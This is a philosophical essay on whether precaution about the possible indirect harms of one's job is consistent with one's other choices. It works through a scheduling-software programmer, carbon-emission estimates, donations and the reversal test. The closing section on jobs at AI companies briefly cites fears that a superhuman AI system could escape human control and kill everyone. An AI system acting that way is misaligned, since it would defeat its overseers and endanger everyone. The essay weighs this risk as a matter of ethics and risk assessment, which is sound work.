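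He offers the rule as a heuristic and describes two kinds of case where it fails. Sometimes a law can't ban the harmful version of an activity without also stopping useful ones. 80,000 Hours lists lobbying for special favours among jobs that probably do too much harm, but a law against it might also silence charities. In other cases the law is wrong, and careful civil disobedience is the right way to change it.

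Marketing for gambling is also on the list, and the public knows what that industry does. So the legality rule is more permissive than the 80,000 Hours procedure. Schultz would also condemn some legal jobs, but only in clear cases where the work does harm, requires deliberate deception and is essential to what the industry does wrong. The programmer's role is essential, but she isn't deceiving anyone.

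Kaufman's rule can give the programmer a definite answer about a harm she can describe. Suppose her software helps customers schedule workers with only eight hours between shifts. European Union law generally entitles workers to eleven hours' rest in each day, so this would already be illegal in most European warehouses. American federal law sets no such minimum for most adults, so there she would have to guess what informed voters would do. The rule doesn't work for harms that nobody has described, because voters can't ban them. Someone who sold leaded petrol in 1926 would have passed the test, because even the experts couldn't have told voters what small doses do to children.

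### Harms that nobody has measured

The Oxford post also warns that a donor can easily count the lives she saves but not the lives her job damages, and so may think too well of herself. The warning is fair, but the good she does can be diffuse too. GiveWell estimated that a $7.2 million grant in 2020 would provide 1.6 million bednets and save about 1,700 lives, or one for every 940 nets, and no parent can know whether their net saved a child. The benefit can still be estimated because researchers have studied bednets thoroughly. Someone could study rota software too, by comparing accidents and sick leave in warehouses that adopted it with those in similar warehouses that didn't. Even a harm that is indirect and small for each person can be measured once someone has thought of it and has a comparison group.

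Without such a study, a gap in the evidence can be mistaken for evidence that a job does no harm. In the survey of professions, consulting scores zero because a field experiment suggested that consultants earn about what they contribute. Medicine, apart from research, also scores zero, but only because the economists found no studies of it. Engineers and programmers get a benefit of $18,720 per job, based on a single comparison of countries with more and fewer engineering students. That figure should give the programmer little comfort, since it would be the same whether she wrote scheduling software or software for hospitals. On Steel's reading, even the weak version of the precautionary principle forbids treating a missing number as a zero.

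Schultz counts something as harm only if it *foreseeably* risks making someone's life worse, so under his definition an effect that nobody could predict isn't a harm. This may be the right way to decide whom to blame, but a job could still cause warehouse workers to lose sleep even if nobody could have predicted it.

80,000 Hours lists conditions under which people are more likely to do harm by accident, such as working in a new field, getting poor feedback or having no expert consensus. It wrote the list for people trying to solve large social problems, but poor feedback is a problem for the programmer too. Her firm hears from the managers who buy the software, but hardly ever from the people whose shifts it arranges. That gives her a reason to ask those people how it affects them, but it doesn't show that the software harms them.

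The Goldman estimate has the advantage of not requiring anyone to name the harm. If a bank were causing 1.7 million deaths a year, by whatever route, somebody would have noticed. The programmer can try the same reasoning on her firm. If all 200 employees gave as much as she does, the firm would have to destroy about 17,500 healthy years annually to outweigh their donations. If the whole loss fell on 100,000 warehouse workers, each would lose about a sixth of a healthy year every year, and somebody would almost certainly complain. If it were spread over ten million people, each would lose about fifteen hours a year without ever knowing it.

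## Is it inconsistent to be precautionary about one's job and not about comparable risks?

The programmer's firm isn't the only possible source of a thinly spread harm. She might contribute to one whenever she orders a parcel, flies to see her sister, gives to charity or starts a new job. If she resigns because her software might be hurting somebody but carries on with everything else, a critic can accuse her of picking and choosing. This *consistency objection* has five steps:

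1. The programmer's job might do indirect harm that she can't name.
2. She treats that possibility as a sufficient reason to leave.
3. Her purchases, travel, donations and next job might also do indirect harm that she can't name.
4. A reason that is sufficient in one case is sufficient in every other case, unless the cases differ in some way that matters.
5. So unless she can point to such a difference, she must either give up those other things too or stop treating the possibility as a sufficient reason to leave.

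The third step is hard to deny. 80,000 Hours points out that any doctor will eventually make a mistake that may kill a patient, and that even vegans eat grain, whose harvest typically kills some field mice. A hermit in the woods would do less damage, but would also give up nearly every chance to help anyone. Since everything we do might cause harm, the possibility of harm can't be a sufficient reason to give something up.

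The programmer can accept this and still resign. She only has to change the second step to say that her job might do *more* harm than the alternatives, or that its harm is easier to avoid. Stein (2023), in *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in holding that rational choice always involves comparing particular options. The time of day may help someone choose between coffee and tea, but it rarely decides between coffee and vodka. Similarly, a suspicion might settle a choice between two similar jobs without settling whether to go on holiday. But the programmer still has to say what the difference is, which requires some idea of how much harm the other things do.

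### One person's carbon emissions

Carbon emissions are a good comparison because the harm is diffuse and indirect, like the harm she suspects at work, and researchers have tried to measure one person's share of it.

In an early estimate published in 2011, the philosopher John Nolt calculated that an average American born in 1960 will account for about one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases that contribute to climate change by 2040. If climate change kills or seriously harms two billion people over the next thousand years, that share amounts to one person. Eriksson's *Calculating individual contributions to climate change* says Nolt's method starts by dividing America's emissions by its population. Eriksson reports complaints that some Americans emit far more than others and that nobody can say with much accuracy how many people will suffer in the distant future.

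Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, objects to the multiplication itself. Suppose you must either give one person a lethal dose of poison or divide the same dose among two billion people. These are equally bad by Nolt's arithmetic, but the second would hurt almost nobody. Kawall admits that the analogy is imperfect because billions of other people are also emitting. That matters because if others have already put nearly a lethal dose in every cup, an extra drop could matter a great deal. We therefore need to know what a little more carbon does on top of everyone else's.

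*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates how many deaths result from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. It calculates the extra warming in each year until 2100, then multiplies that by the effect of warming on the death rate, based on three large studies, and by the number of people expected to die that year anyway. The total is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. An average American emits 1,276 tonnes in a lifetime, which comes to 0.29 deaths.

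The number of deaths a person's emissions cause depends on how much everyone else emits. Bressler's main scenario has 4.1 °C of warming by 2100, and the death rate rises faster as the world gets hotter. In that scenario, a million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 cause five deaths in the late 2040s but 40 in the last five years of the century. If governments hold warming to 2.4 °C, an American's lifetime emissions cause about 0.14 deaths instead of 0.29.

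The uncertainty is also large. In the main scenario, Bressler's low and high estimates work out to about −0.22 and 0.87 deaths per American, where a negative figure means the emissions prevent more deaths from temperature than they cause. Bressler thinks the central figure is probably too low because the estimates leave out floods, wars, hunger and infectious disease.

| Estimate | Harm from an average American's lifetime emissions |
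|---|---|
| Nolt | One or two people killed or seriously harmed |
| Bressler's 2021 model, 4.1 °C of warming | 0.29 deaths by 2100 |
| Bressler's 2021 model, 2.4 °C of warming | 0.14 deaths by 2100 |
| Bressler's 2025 model | 0.18 deaths by 2300 |
| Bressler's 2025 model, if people stay as vulnerable to heat as now | 0.5 deaths by 2300 |
| John Broome | Half a year of life, or six to seven years if the world does very little |

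The newer model is from Bressler (2025), *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*. The paper also finds that 83% of the deaths would be in low and lower-middle-income countries. The last row comes from the abstracts in the philosopher John Broome's *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*.

### Does a single drive do any harm?

Some philosophers think that individual emissions are no worse than the programmer's parcel. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, argue that nobody has a moral duty to avoid emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas just for fun, for example by taking a Sunday drive in a gas guzzler. In *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell replies to their claim that such emissions make no difference. If a large quantity of gas does harm, there may be some smallest quantity that would have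 done the same harm. If so, the molecule that brings the total up to that quantity makes a difference. Suppose every thousandth tonne causes a death and nobody knows how close the total is to the next thousand. Each tonne then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death.

Broome adds that the weather is chaotic, so a Sunday drive will eventually change where typhoons form and who catches cholera. The drive will cause some deaths and prevent others. Nobody can know which, but the drive also warms the climate slightly, which does harm on average.

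Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, replies that Broome's argument proves too much. Breathing out also releases carbon dioxide, so Broome would have to say that people do wrong whenever they take a breath they could have skipped. Staying at home changes the weather just as driving does, so he would have to condemn both.

The second point seems mistaken to me. The changes to the weather are a case of what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, so they cancel in expectation. That leaves the warming, and only the drive adds to it. Breathing isn't a good counterexample either, because plants recently took the same carbon out of the air. Bakshi says Broome can't use this reply because Broome looks only at expected harm, but if a breath adds no carbon to the air over the whole cycle, its expected harm from warming is zero.

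Bakshi is right, though, that a tiny expected harm isn't enough to make an act wrong. It also matters how much we would have to give up to avoid the harm. Kawall notes that most Americans would find it extremely hard to cut their emissions to almost nothing, and could hardly keep their jobs if they tried.

But they can pay somebody else to cut emissions. In *The focus on emissions*, Broome estimates that a tonne of carbon dioxide shortens people's lives by about four hours in total, and that a reliable offset costs around $10 a tonne. At that price, an average American could offset a lifetime of emissions for $12,760. Broome expects the price to rise dramatically as people use up the cheap opportunities.

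Broome doesn't think utilitarians should buy offsets, because the same $10 given to a malaria charity would buy more than 500 hours of life. But someone who believes we shouldn't harm others has a separate reason to offset, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. So two people could both fly with a clear conscience, one because she gives the money to charity and the other because she cancels her emissions.

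### Donations that save lives

Giving to a malaria charity might do harm too. NickLaing (2023), in *NickLaing's Quick takes*, discusses what people on the EA Forum call the "meat eater problem". People who survive malaria go on to eat animals, many of which suffer on farms, and that suffering could outweigh the good of saving human lives. Laing, who writes from Uganda, would rather call it the "meat eating problem", because the harm comes from farming and it seems unfair to name the problem after some of the poorest people on earth. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, points out that the problem isn't specific to poor people, since saving lives in rich countries has the same effect.

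Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a donation gives somebody 30 more years of life and that each chicken they eat has lived for six weeks. If they eat 1,000 chickens in those years, the chickens live for about 115 years in total. The donation then does more harm than good if a year of a chicken's life is more than about 26% as bad as a year of the person's life is good. If they eat only 50 chickens, the total is less than six years, and a chicken's year would have to be more than five times as bad as the person's year is good. So a donor could reasonably worry about this in a country where people eat many chickens and not in one where they eat few. She also has to decide how much a chicken's suffering matters, which she can't learn from a survey of diets.

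The worry also doesn't stop at meat. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) follows the effects of safer seat belts:

- They prevent deaths, which is good.
- The survivors eat meat, which is bad for animals.
- Safer cars encourage driving, and so more parking lots, which leave less room for wild animals that would have led short and painful lives. This may be good.
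- More driving warms the climate and may make politics less stable, which is bad.
- People who see fewer early deaths may feel less threatened and plan further ahead, which is good.

The verdict changes at each step, so it depends on where the analyst stops.

The programmer could also be inconsistent in how far she traces the effects of each choice. Suppose she follows the effects of her job until she reaches a possible harm, such as small shops closing, but follows the effects of her donation only until she reaches the child whose life it saves. She could make almost any job look worse than almost any donation this way. To compare them fairly, she has to follow both for roughly as many steps, or use the same rule for deciding when an effect is too speculative to count.

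Donations may still differ from jobs in a way that matters. Pummer, in *Risky Giving*, takes seriously the complaint that aid can prop up corrupt officials or draw people away from work that supported them. But he distinguishes between two kinds of risk, using a hundred people who are dying of an illness and have only a 20% chance of survival:

- In one case, a drug in the water supply raises their chances to 80%, even after allowing for a 10% chance that the drug itself kills them.
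- In the other, a different drug raises their chances to 90%, but a hundred healthy people also drink the water, and the drug gives each of them a 10% chance of dying.

Both drugs save 60 people on balance, but the second does so by saving 70 of the sick and killing 10 of the healthy. The second seems harder to justify, because the healthy people it puts at risk have nothing to gain. Pummer thinks malaria charities are mostly like the first case, since the people who bear the risks tend to get the nets themselves or live in a region that benefits from less malaria.

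The programmer could use this to explain why she gives to charity but worries about her job. If her software makes warehouse workers lose some sleep and the savings go to the owners, it resembles the second case. If the workers also get shifts that suit them better, it's closer to the first. But she must have a particular harm in mind to say who bears it. Pummer also grants that every act carries some risk to strangers, and he thinks imposing such risks can be permissible but needs a larger benefit to justify it.

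### A ledger for quitting and flying

Suppose the programmer could quantify the effects of each choice. Resigning would cost her $30,000 and spare other people an expected loss of 0.1 years of life. Skipping a holiday flight would cost her $500, the value of the lost enjoyment minus the fare she saves, and spare other people an expected loss of 0.01 years of life.

| | Cost to her | Life-years spared | Cost per life-year |
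|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | $30,000 | 0.1 | $300,000 |
| Skip one flight | $500 | 0.01 | $50,000 |

If she would pay $400,000 to prevent others from losing a year of life, she should resign and skip the flight. If she would pay $100,000, she should keep the job and skip the flight, and if she would pay only $20,000, she should keep the job and fly. There is no amount at which she should both resign and fly, so doing both is inconsistent if these numbers are right and nothing else matters to her.

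The ledger shows only that she should start by skipping flights, not that she should skip them instead of resigning. For $30,000 she could skip 60 flights and spare others 0.6 years, but she can't skip that many if she takes only two a year.

The result also depends on the figure assumed for the flight's harm, 0.01 life-years (about 88 hours), which is high. Broome estimates that it takes 22 tonnes of carbon dioxide to do that much damage, far more than one passenger's share of a flight. If her share is two tonnes, skipping the flight spares others only eight hours of life, at a cost of about $550,000 per life-year. Resigning then costs less per life-year, so she can fly without contradicting herself.

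But she could offset those two tonnes for $20, or about $22,000 per life-year. If she gives up $30,000 to spare others 0.1 years but won't spend $20 on an offset, she is again open to the charge of inconsistency, unless she has some reason to distrust offsets. Other estimates of the flight's harm are higher. Earth911's *The Price Tag on a Ton of Carbon* reports on a March 2026 study in *Nature* that implies each long-haul flight eventually does about $2,500 of damage, five times what skipping it would cost her.

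The ledger also leaves out her donations. If she gives a tenth of her salary to the Against Malaria Foundation and resigning costs her $30,000 in salary, she will give $3,000 less. At GiveWell's $5,500 per life saved and Broome's 30 years per life, her resignation would lose about 16 years of life through reduced donations and spare others the loss of 0.1 years. She might reply that failing to save people is less bad than harming them, but it would have to be about 160 times less bad to make up the difference.

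### When the harm could be anything

The figure of 0.1 life-years was invented, and the programmer has no real estimate to replace it. Suppose she can say only that resigning would spare others between 0 and 10 life-years. If the true figure is 10, resigning costs $3,000 per life-year and is much better value than skipping the flight, but if it's 0, she gives up $30,000 for nothing. Resigning and skipping the flight are equally good value at 0.6 life-years, which is well inside the range.

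A range of 0 to 10 life-years fits many different averages. The middle of the range, 5 life-years, would make resigning look excellent at $6,000 per life-year. But if there is a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of losing 10 life-years, the average is 0.1, the figure she started with. So the ledger supports neither the critic's claim that she should skip the flight first nor her own case for resigning.

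Her next job might also do anywhere from 0 to 10 life-years of harm, so the range for the difference between the two jobs should probably run from −10 to 10.

The critic can also replace the flight with a purchase whose harms are as uncertain as the job's. Suppose the programmer wants a $50 lamp, and for all she knows, its manufacture harms someone. If a possible harm of up to 10 life-years were enough to make her give up $30,000, it should easily be enough to make her give up the lamp. To answer, she has to explain why the job's possible harm has a higher upper limit than the lamp's.

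### Is a job different?

A fairly good explanation is that her job takes up far more of her time and skill than a purchase does. She spends about 1,900 hours a year on software that arranges shifts for 100,000 people, and a few minutes buying a lamp. The firm has 200 employees, so her share is 500 of those people. Buying the lamp is unlikely to affect as many people as much.

Time at work increases the possible benefits too, so this is a reason to examine the job more closely, not to leave it. An employee may even be able to reduce a diffuse harm more by staying than by leaving. *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (Baldassare, Lute and colleagues, 2025) models the pledges of 3,084 companies to cut emissions. It estimates that more than 92% of them would each save at least one life by 2100 if they kept their pledges, and that all the companies together would save over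 4.4 million. If a company's pledge would save ten lives and an employee raises the chance that the company keeps it by five percentage points, she saves half a life on average. That is more than the 0.29 deaths that Bressler's central estimate attributes to an average American's lifetime emissions.

Another difference is that employees help to make the product. Schultz argues that we can't condemn everyone connected to a harmful industry. If a receptionist at an arms company does wrong, perhaps the shop that sells it printer paper does too, and the postal worker who delivers its mail. He puts most of the responsibility on people in essential roles. The programmer has such a role at her own firm, but her connection to the lamp factory is more like the postal worker's to the arms company.

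The philosopher Bernard Williams made a deeper argument about responsibility in 1973, using the example of George, a chemist with small children and poor health who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George strongly opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thinks a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job, and that this advice overlooks his *integrity*. In Williams's view, George's convictions are part of what makes his life his own, so he can't treat them as just one more item to weigh against other people's projects.

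If Williams is right, George can refuse to develop weapons and still take a flight that does more expected harm. He isn't ranking everything he does by cost per life-year, so he isn't inconsistent when his choices don't follow that ranking.

But George knows what the laboratory makes. Schultz also counts people as accomplices only if they know what is wrong with their work. The programmer, like nearly everyone, objects to hurting people, but that doesn't set scheduling software apart from other work. If she learned that customers were using it to cut rest breaks, she could say, like George, that she won't help with that. Until then, integrity gives her a reason to find out what she is helping with. It would also be too convenient if people could call any preference a matter of integrity. Kawall worries that people who concentrate on avoiding wrongdoing themselves may do little to influence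 anyone else.

Having a better alternative gives her a stronger defence. 80,000 Hours thinks that people in harmful jobs can often find a harmless one nearby that is almost as good in other ways. If the programmer can move to a firm that pays $1,000 less, saving others 0.1 life-years costs her only $10,000 per life-year, and she should do that before she skips a $500 flight. The same reasoning applies to what she buys, since she may be able to take a train instead of flying.

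The programmer could also say that she has better evidence about her job than about the flight. That would be a good reply if it were true, and an employee may well see internal complaints that customers don't. But she only suspects that her software does harm, whereas climate scientists have studied the effects of carbon dioxide for decades, so on the evidence she should worry about the flight first.

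Finally, she can't investigate everything. If she buys 500 things a year, spending an hour checking each would take 500 hours. Checking her job might take 20, and it probably affects more people than any one of the purchases. It's reasonable to start with the job, even if she never gets round to the lamp. But lack of time excuses only what she hasn't looked into, so she can't use it as a reason to ignore the $20 offset once a friend has told her about it.

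### More precaution or less?

Even if none of these replies works and the programmer is inconsistent, the critic can't conclude that she should keep her job, because she could also become consistent by resigning and giving up the flight. Her inconsistency means only that she has made a mistake somewhere. She can still be right that her software does harm, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about lung cancer.

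The programmer has to decide which of her judgements is more secure. Bakshi relies on the principle that a moral theory must be wrong if it forbids something plainly acceptable, such as breathing. Eating grain is also plainly acceptable, so if her reason for leaving her job would forbid her to eat bread, she should give up the reason.

Flying is a less clear case. Many thoughtful people think we should fly less, so a reason that counts against flying may be a good reason. Kawall gives a harder example, suggesting that people who worry about their emissions could have one child fewer than planned. If each descendant has one child, that prevents the emissions of 40 people over 40 generations. This assumes that people will keep emitting for a thousand years, which seems unlikely. Many couples would also find having one child fewer a far greater sacrifice than changing jobs. Someone could accept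 that the reason applies to having children and still think the sacrifice is too great.

The critic's argument is strongest when it compares the job to activities that nobody could or should give up, but those comparisons count only against the bare claim that the job *might* do harm. If the critic instead picks a risk that is cheap to avoid, the programmer can agree and buy the offset.

### Demanding proof only when a salary is at stake

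People can also be inconsistent in the other direction. Suppose one of the programmer's colleagues stopped using a shampoo after reading about one study in mice. When the programmer suggests asking customers about their rotas, he says nobody has proved the software does any harm.

His partial defence is that leaving a job costs much more than changing shampoo. Suppose switching brands costs him $5 and would avoid a possible harm he values at $1,000. He should switch if he thinks the chance of harm is above 0.5%. If leaving his job would cost $30,000 and avoid a possible harm he values at $100,000, he should leave only if he thinks the chance is above 30%. So he can demand much stronger evidence about the job without being biased.

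But his salary can't justify everything he says. It affects how likely the harm must be before he should leave, not how likely the harm is. The cost of leaving also isn't a reason to avoid asking about the harm. If an afternoon of phone calls costs him $200 and has even a 1% chance of preventing a $100,000 harm, he should make the calls.

One way to tell the difference is to ask him about a rival firm that sells the same kind of software. If he thinks there's a 20% chance that the rival's product is hurting people and a 2% chance that his own is, with no evidence to separate them, his salary is probably affecting his judgement. 80,000 Hours advises people to be especially cautious when they stand to gain money, status or influence from a harm. Schultz is blunter about people who say they have to look out for themselves. He observes that an assassin could say the same, and that most people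 who say it could find other work that pays less.

Someone who wants to leave can be biased in the same way. If the programmer is bored, she may estimate the chance of harm at 20% for her own firm and 2% for the firm that has just offered her a more interesting job.

### The reversal test

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* for a related bias, the preference for keeping things as they are. They were writing about whether to use technology to make people more intelligent. Many people think this would have bad consequences, but hardly anyone thinks it would be good to make people less intelligent. Someone who opposes a change in either direction believes that the present level is about the best possible, which would be a coincidence. Under the test, they have to explain why the present level is so good. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that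 they favour it only because it's what we have now.

The test applies to a quantity that can go up or down, such as the number of workers whose shifts the software schedules. Suppose the programmer thinks adding 10,000 workers to the current 100,000 would be bad, because the software might be hurting them. If she also thinks removing 10,000 would be good, she passes the test. If she thinks that would be bad too, because the software is useful, she has to explain why 100,000 is the right number.

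She may have an explanation. Bostrom and Ord accept that change can be costly or risky in itself, and a warehouse that drops the software will have to retrain its managers. Under the test, people only have to state such reasons, so that others can judge whether the reasons are good enough.

She can apply the same idea by imagining that she already has the other job, even though staying and leaving aren't two directions on a scale. Suppose she could write accounting software instead, and changing jobs in either direction would cost her $10,000 in lost pay and trouble. She says she would need to be paid $50,000 to leave the scheduling firm.

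| | To move from scheduling to accounting | To move from accounting to scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| She values the jobs equally | She needs $10,000 | She needs $10,000 |
| She prefers scheduling by $40,000 | She needs $50,000 | She would pay up to $30,000 |
| She favours whichever job she has | She needs $50,000 | She needs $50,000 |

The first two rows are consistent. In the third, the cost of moving accounts for only $10,000 of the $50,000 she asks for in each direction, so she needs another reason for the remaining $40,000.

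The swap can also help identify people who are too eager to leave. Suppose the programmer imagines writing accounting software and immediately worries that it helps companies hide their profits or lay people off. If she would want to leave that job too, her worry isn't specific to scheduling software, and she may just find it easier to imagine the harms of whatever she is working on.

Passing the test doesn't show that her decision is right. Someone could be perfectly consistent about two jobs and wrong about both.

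### When the charge succeeds

The charge of inconsistency succeeds against the programmer if all five of these are true:

1. She acts on one possible harm and disregards another.
2. The two risks are similar in likelihood, severity and evidence. If all she can say about her job is that it *might* do harm, then anything else that might do harm is similar enough.
3. Guarding against the risk she disregards would cost her no more.
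4. She knows about that risk, or someone has told her.
5. She has no other reason for treating the two differently that she would also accept from somebody else, such as refusing to help with a wrong she can describe.

The charge of inconsistency holds if a worker resigns because of a vague unease, then takes a job that makes her equally uneasy and that she could easily have turned down. It fails if she resigns because customers are using her software to cut rest breaks, even if she still buys a lamp without asking who made it.

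## How does the dispute run over jobs at AI companies?

The programmer can't name the harm she fears, but people who work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or at its rival Anthropic usually can. They fear that an AI system far more capable than people might escape their control and kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade is above 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). (*Alignment* research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want.) In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

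But each employee contributes to this harm only indirectly, through colleagues, executives, rival firms and the behaviour of machines that nobody has built yet. These jobs cause so much argument because people disagree even about whether a given job makes the catastrophe more or less likely.

Suppose a safety researcher's work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points but also makes the models more useful, so that dangerous systems arrive a day sooner. Whether she reduces the risk overall depends on how much an extra year of preparation would cut it. If a year would cut it by 1 point, the lost day adds about 0.003 points, which is less than her work removes, but if a year would cut it by 5 points, the lost day adds about 0.014 points, which is more. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

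### Should an engineer join?

Some people who fear a catastrophe advise every engineer who asks not to join a *frontier* company, one that trains the most capable models. They argue that these companies mainly speed up progress towards machines smarter than people, and that none is on track to make such machines safe.

Critics of working at AI companies don't exempt safety researchers. They argue that much of what a safety team learns also improves the next model, and that having a safety team helps a company justify training it. They doubt that a new recruit could slow a company down from inside, because the most reckless competitor sets the pace. They also argue that a recruit who hopes to raise the alarm one day would know less than the senior staff, could probably do it only once, and might never see a moment when the danger was obvious to outsiders.

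Defenders of these jobs usually reply that somebody has to do alignment work where the models are. If outsiders found a way to make superhuman AI safe, a company with nobody who understood it might not use it. And if a company has even a 20% chance of succeeding, an employee who raises that to 20.01% has done an enormous amount of good. Critics answer that this ignores the harm the same employee may do by leaving everyone else less time to work on the problem. They also think 20% is far too high. The precautionary principle can't settle that disagreement, which is about how AI research works.

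80,000 Hours takes a position in between. In a review published in 2023 and revised in 2024, it counts some jobs at frontier companies among the most valuable anywhere and others as possibly very harmful. The valuable ones include alignment research, protecting models from theft and designing rules for releasing them safely. But most jobs, from building larger models to marketing and sales, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up progress. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding those unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leadership.

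The review draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts. One survey asked whether people who want to reduce the risk should be open to jobs that make AI more capable. A respondent who favoured such jobs pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The respondent argued that one more researcher would therefore add only about 1/6,000 to the field's effort, and that what that person learned could later be worth much more to safety work.

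All 6,000 authors could say the same, which is the usual problem with excusing a diffuse harm because one person's share of it is small. The respondent partly allowed for this by not extending the argument to large companies and funders. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions, though it doesn't claim the argument always fails. It gives little weight to replaceability, partly because a company that offers someone a job presumably expects better work from them than from the next candidate.

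80,000 Hours also doubts that speed is always bad. If companies held back now while the world's supply of computing power kept growing, progress might later come in a sudden jump. An unusually careful company might also do good by staying ahead of careless ones. Both are possible, but people could use these arguments to defend almost any job at a frontier company, so an applicant needs some evidence that they apply to the job she is considering.

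For people who do join, 80,000 Hours suggests some easy precautions: keeping friends and savings outside the company, noticing if their role changes, and staying ready to quit.

### Saunders's test

Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, sets a higher standard. He worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a human can.) One of his principles is that people shouldn't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Anyone who wants to take such a risk has to make a case that

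- includes the costs and risks to the rest of society,
- examines the risks as rigorously as the benefits,
- shows a large margin (benefits of 1.1 times the costs aren't enough, but 10 times might be), and
- goes to independent reviewers, who check it for bias.

Saunders's example is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it wouldn't. He could accept the test on that evidence, but he thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere would probably have been too high.

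This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. It partly avoids Sunstein's charge of paralysis because it counts benefits, including reductions in other risks. Still, Saunders says he fears the consequences of action more than those of inaction, because some failures are permanent.

People who expect AI to cure diseases think that delaying it would lead to many deaths. About 65 million people, or 0.8% of those now alive, are likely to die each year over the next decade. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would save lives on balance among people alive today only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Delay is much easier to justify if future generations count too.

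Saunders wrote the principle for decisions such as whether to release a model, and few jobs would meet it. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable believes the work reduces risk overall, but sees about a 25% chance that it is a terrible mistake. If the possible good and the possible harm are equally large, the expected good is three times the expected harm. To reach Saunders's margin of ten, the possible good would have to be more than three times as large as the possible harm.

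Saunders recommends that an employee leave, as the safest default, when warning signs show that she can't uphold her principles in the job. These signs include leaders who withhold important information or whom nobody can hold accountable. He left OpenAI for similar reasons. The first draft of its safety framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew was in the most dangerous category. OpenAI added a commitment after he and others objected, but the chief executive still had the main say over whether a model was safe enough. When Saunders left, he received an agreement under which departing staff could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI later took steps to undo this.

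Saunders could describe everything he objected to and apply the same tests to any other employer, so he has a much better answer to the charge of inconsistency than the programmer does.

### The tobacco comparison

Critics accuse AI staff of excusing themselves by a standard they wouldn't apply to tobacco workers. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people within ten years amounts to an expected 80 million deaths a year, ten times as many. Yet people who would never work for a cigarette company describe AI staff as decent people trying to do good. The critics suspect the main difference is tobacco's decades of stigma. They add that most AI staff have heard the warnings, some from their own chief executives.

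Defenders reply that most AI staff don't believe their work has the effects critics fear, so they aren't knowingly doing harm. In the defenders' view, failing to take the objections seriously is a fault, but a common one. This may be right about how much to blame staff, but it doesn't help anyone choose a job, because harmful work could kill just as many people when it's done in good faith. Critics also point out that people can owe something for harm they didn't foresee, as when someone works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam.

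A better reply is that the risks aren't comparable, because doctors have observed the deaths from smoking, whereas the deaths from AI are a forecast. An alignment researcher, unlike a cigarette salesman, may also be reducing the danger.

Someone who plans to join an AI company to make its models safer can test whether she is being fair by imagining a chemist who joins a cigarette company to make its products less deadly and says that a less scrupulous chemist would otherwise get the job. She is at least consistent if she takes the chemist's argument seriously, but if she finds it ridiculous, she has to explain why her own plan is different. Someone who sells AI subscriptions can't use this defence as easily, because that job doesn't directly make the models safer.

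### When fear of speeding up AI stops useful work

Other people make the opposite charge, that safety researchers are too afraid of speeding up AI. Some researchers turn down jobs at AI companies, keep results secret or avoid certain kinds of research for fear of helping someone build more powerful models. These critics say such researchers are ignoring the risk of leaving safety work undone. If worried people stay away, the companies will carry on with fewer staff who care about the danger. Alignment researchers will also make slower progress if they share less with one another.

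The critics blame loss aversion and the feeling that people become responsible for a problem only when they do something about it. They also see a double standard for speculative effects. A researcher may readily believe that one paper will bring dangerous AI closer but doubt that well-known researchers who worry about AI make the problem more respectable, even though both claims are about equally hard to check.

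Safety researchers can answer that speeding up AI leaves less time for safety work, so ignoring that harm would be selective too. Projects vary widely in how much they speed up AI relative to how much they improve safety, so researchers have to judge each one separately.

Safety work can be hard to separate from work that speeds up AI, because a safer model is often a better product. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. This made models easier to control, but it arguably also sped up the field. Some researchers think nearly all useful safety work has both effects. If they are right, avoiding everything that speeds up AI would mean giving up nearly all useful safety research.

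A researcher can sometimes take a precaution that requires less sacrifice. If she has an idea that others will have to discover anyway to build more powerful AI, she can keep it private, think about how to make it safe, and publish once somebody else has.

Each side also accuses the other of believing what is convenient. An employee with a high salary and interesting work has a motive to think ordinary company research will solve alignment. A theorist at a non-profit may also enjoy their work, and has a motive to think company research is hopeless. Neither motive is evidence about which research works. The employee can reduce hers by giving away the difference between her salary and what a safety job elsewhere would pay.

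### Resignations and doubts in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to Nolan, Coxon thinks OpenAI's staff haven't absorbed what is at stake. Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff have, but that they are racing to build superintelligence first because they don't trust anyone else to do it as responsibly.

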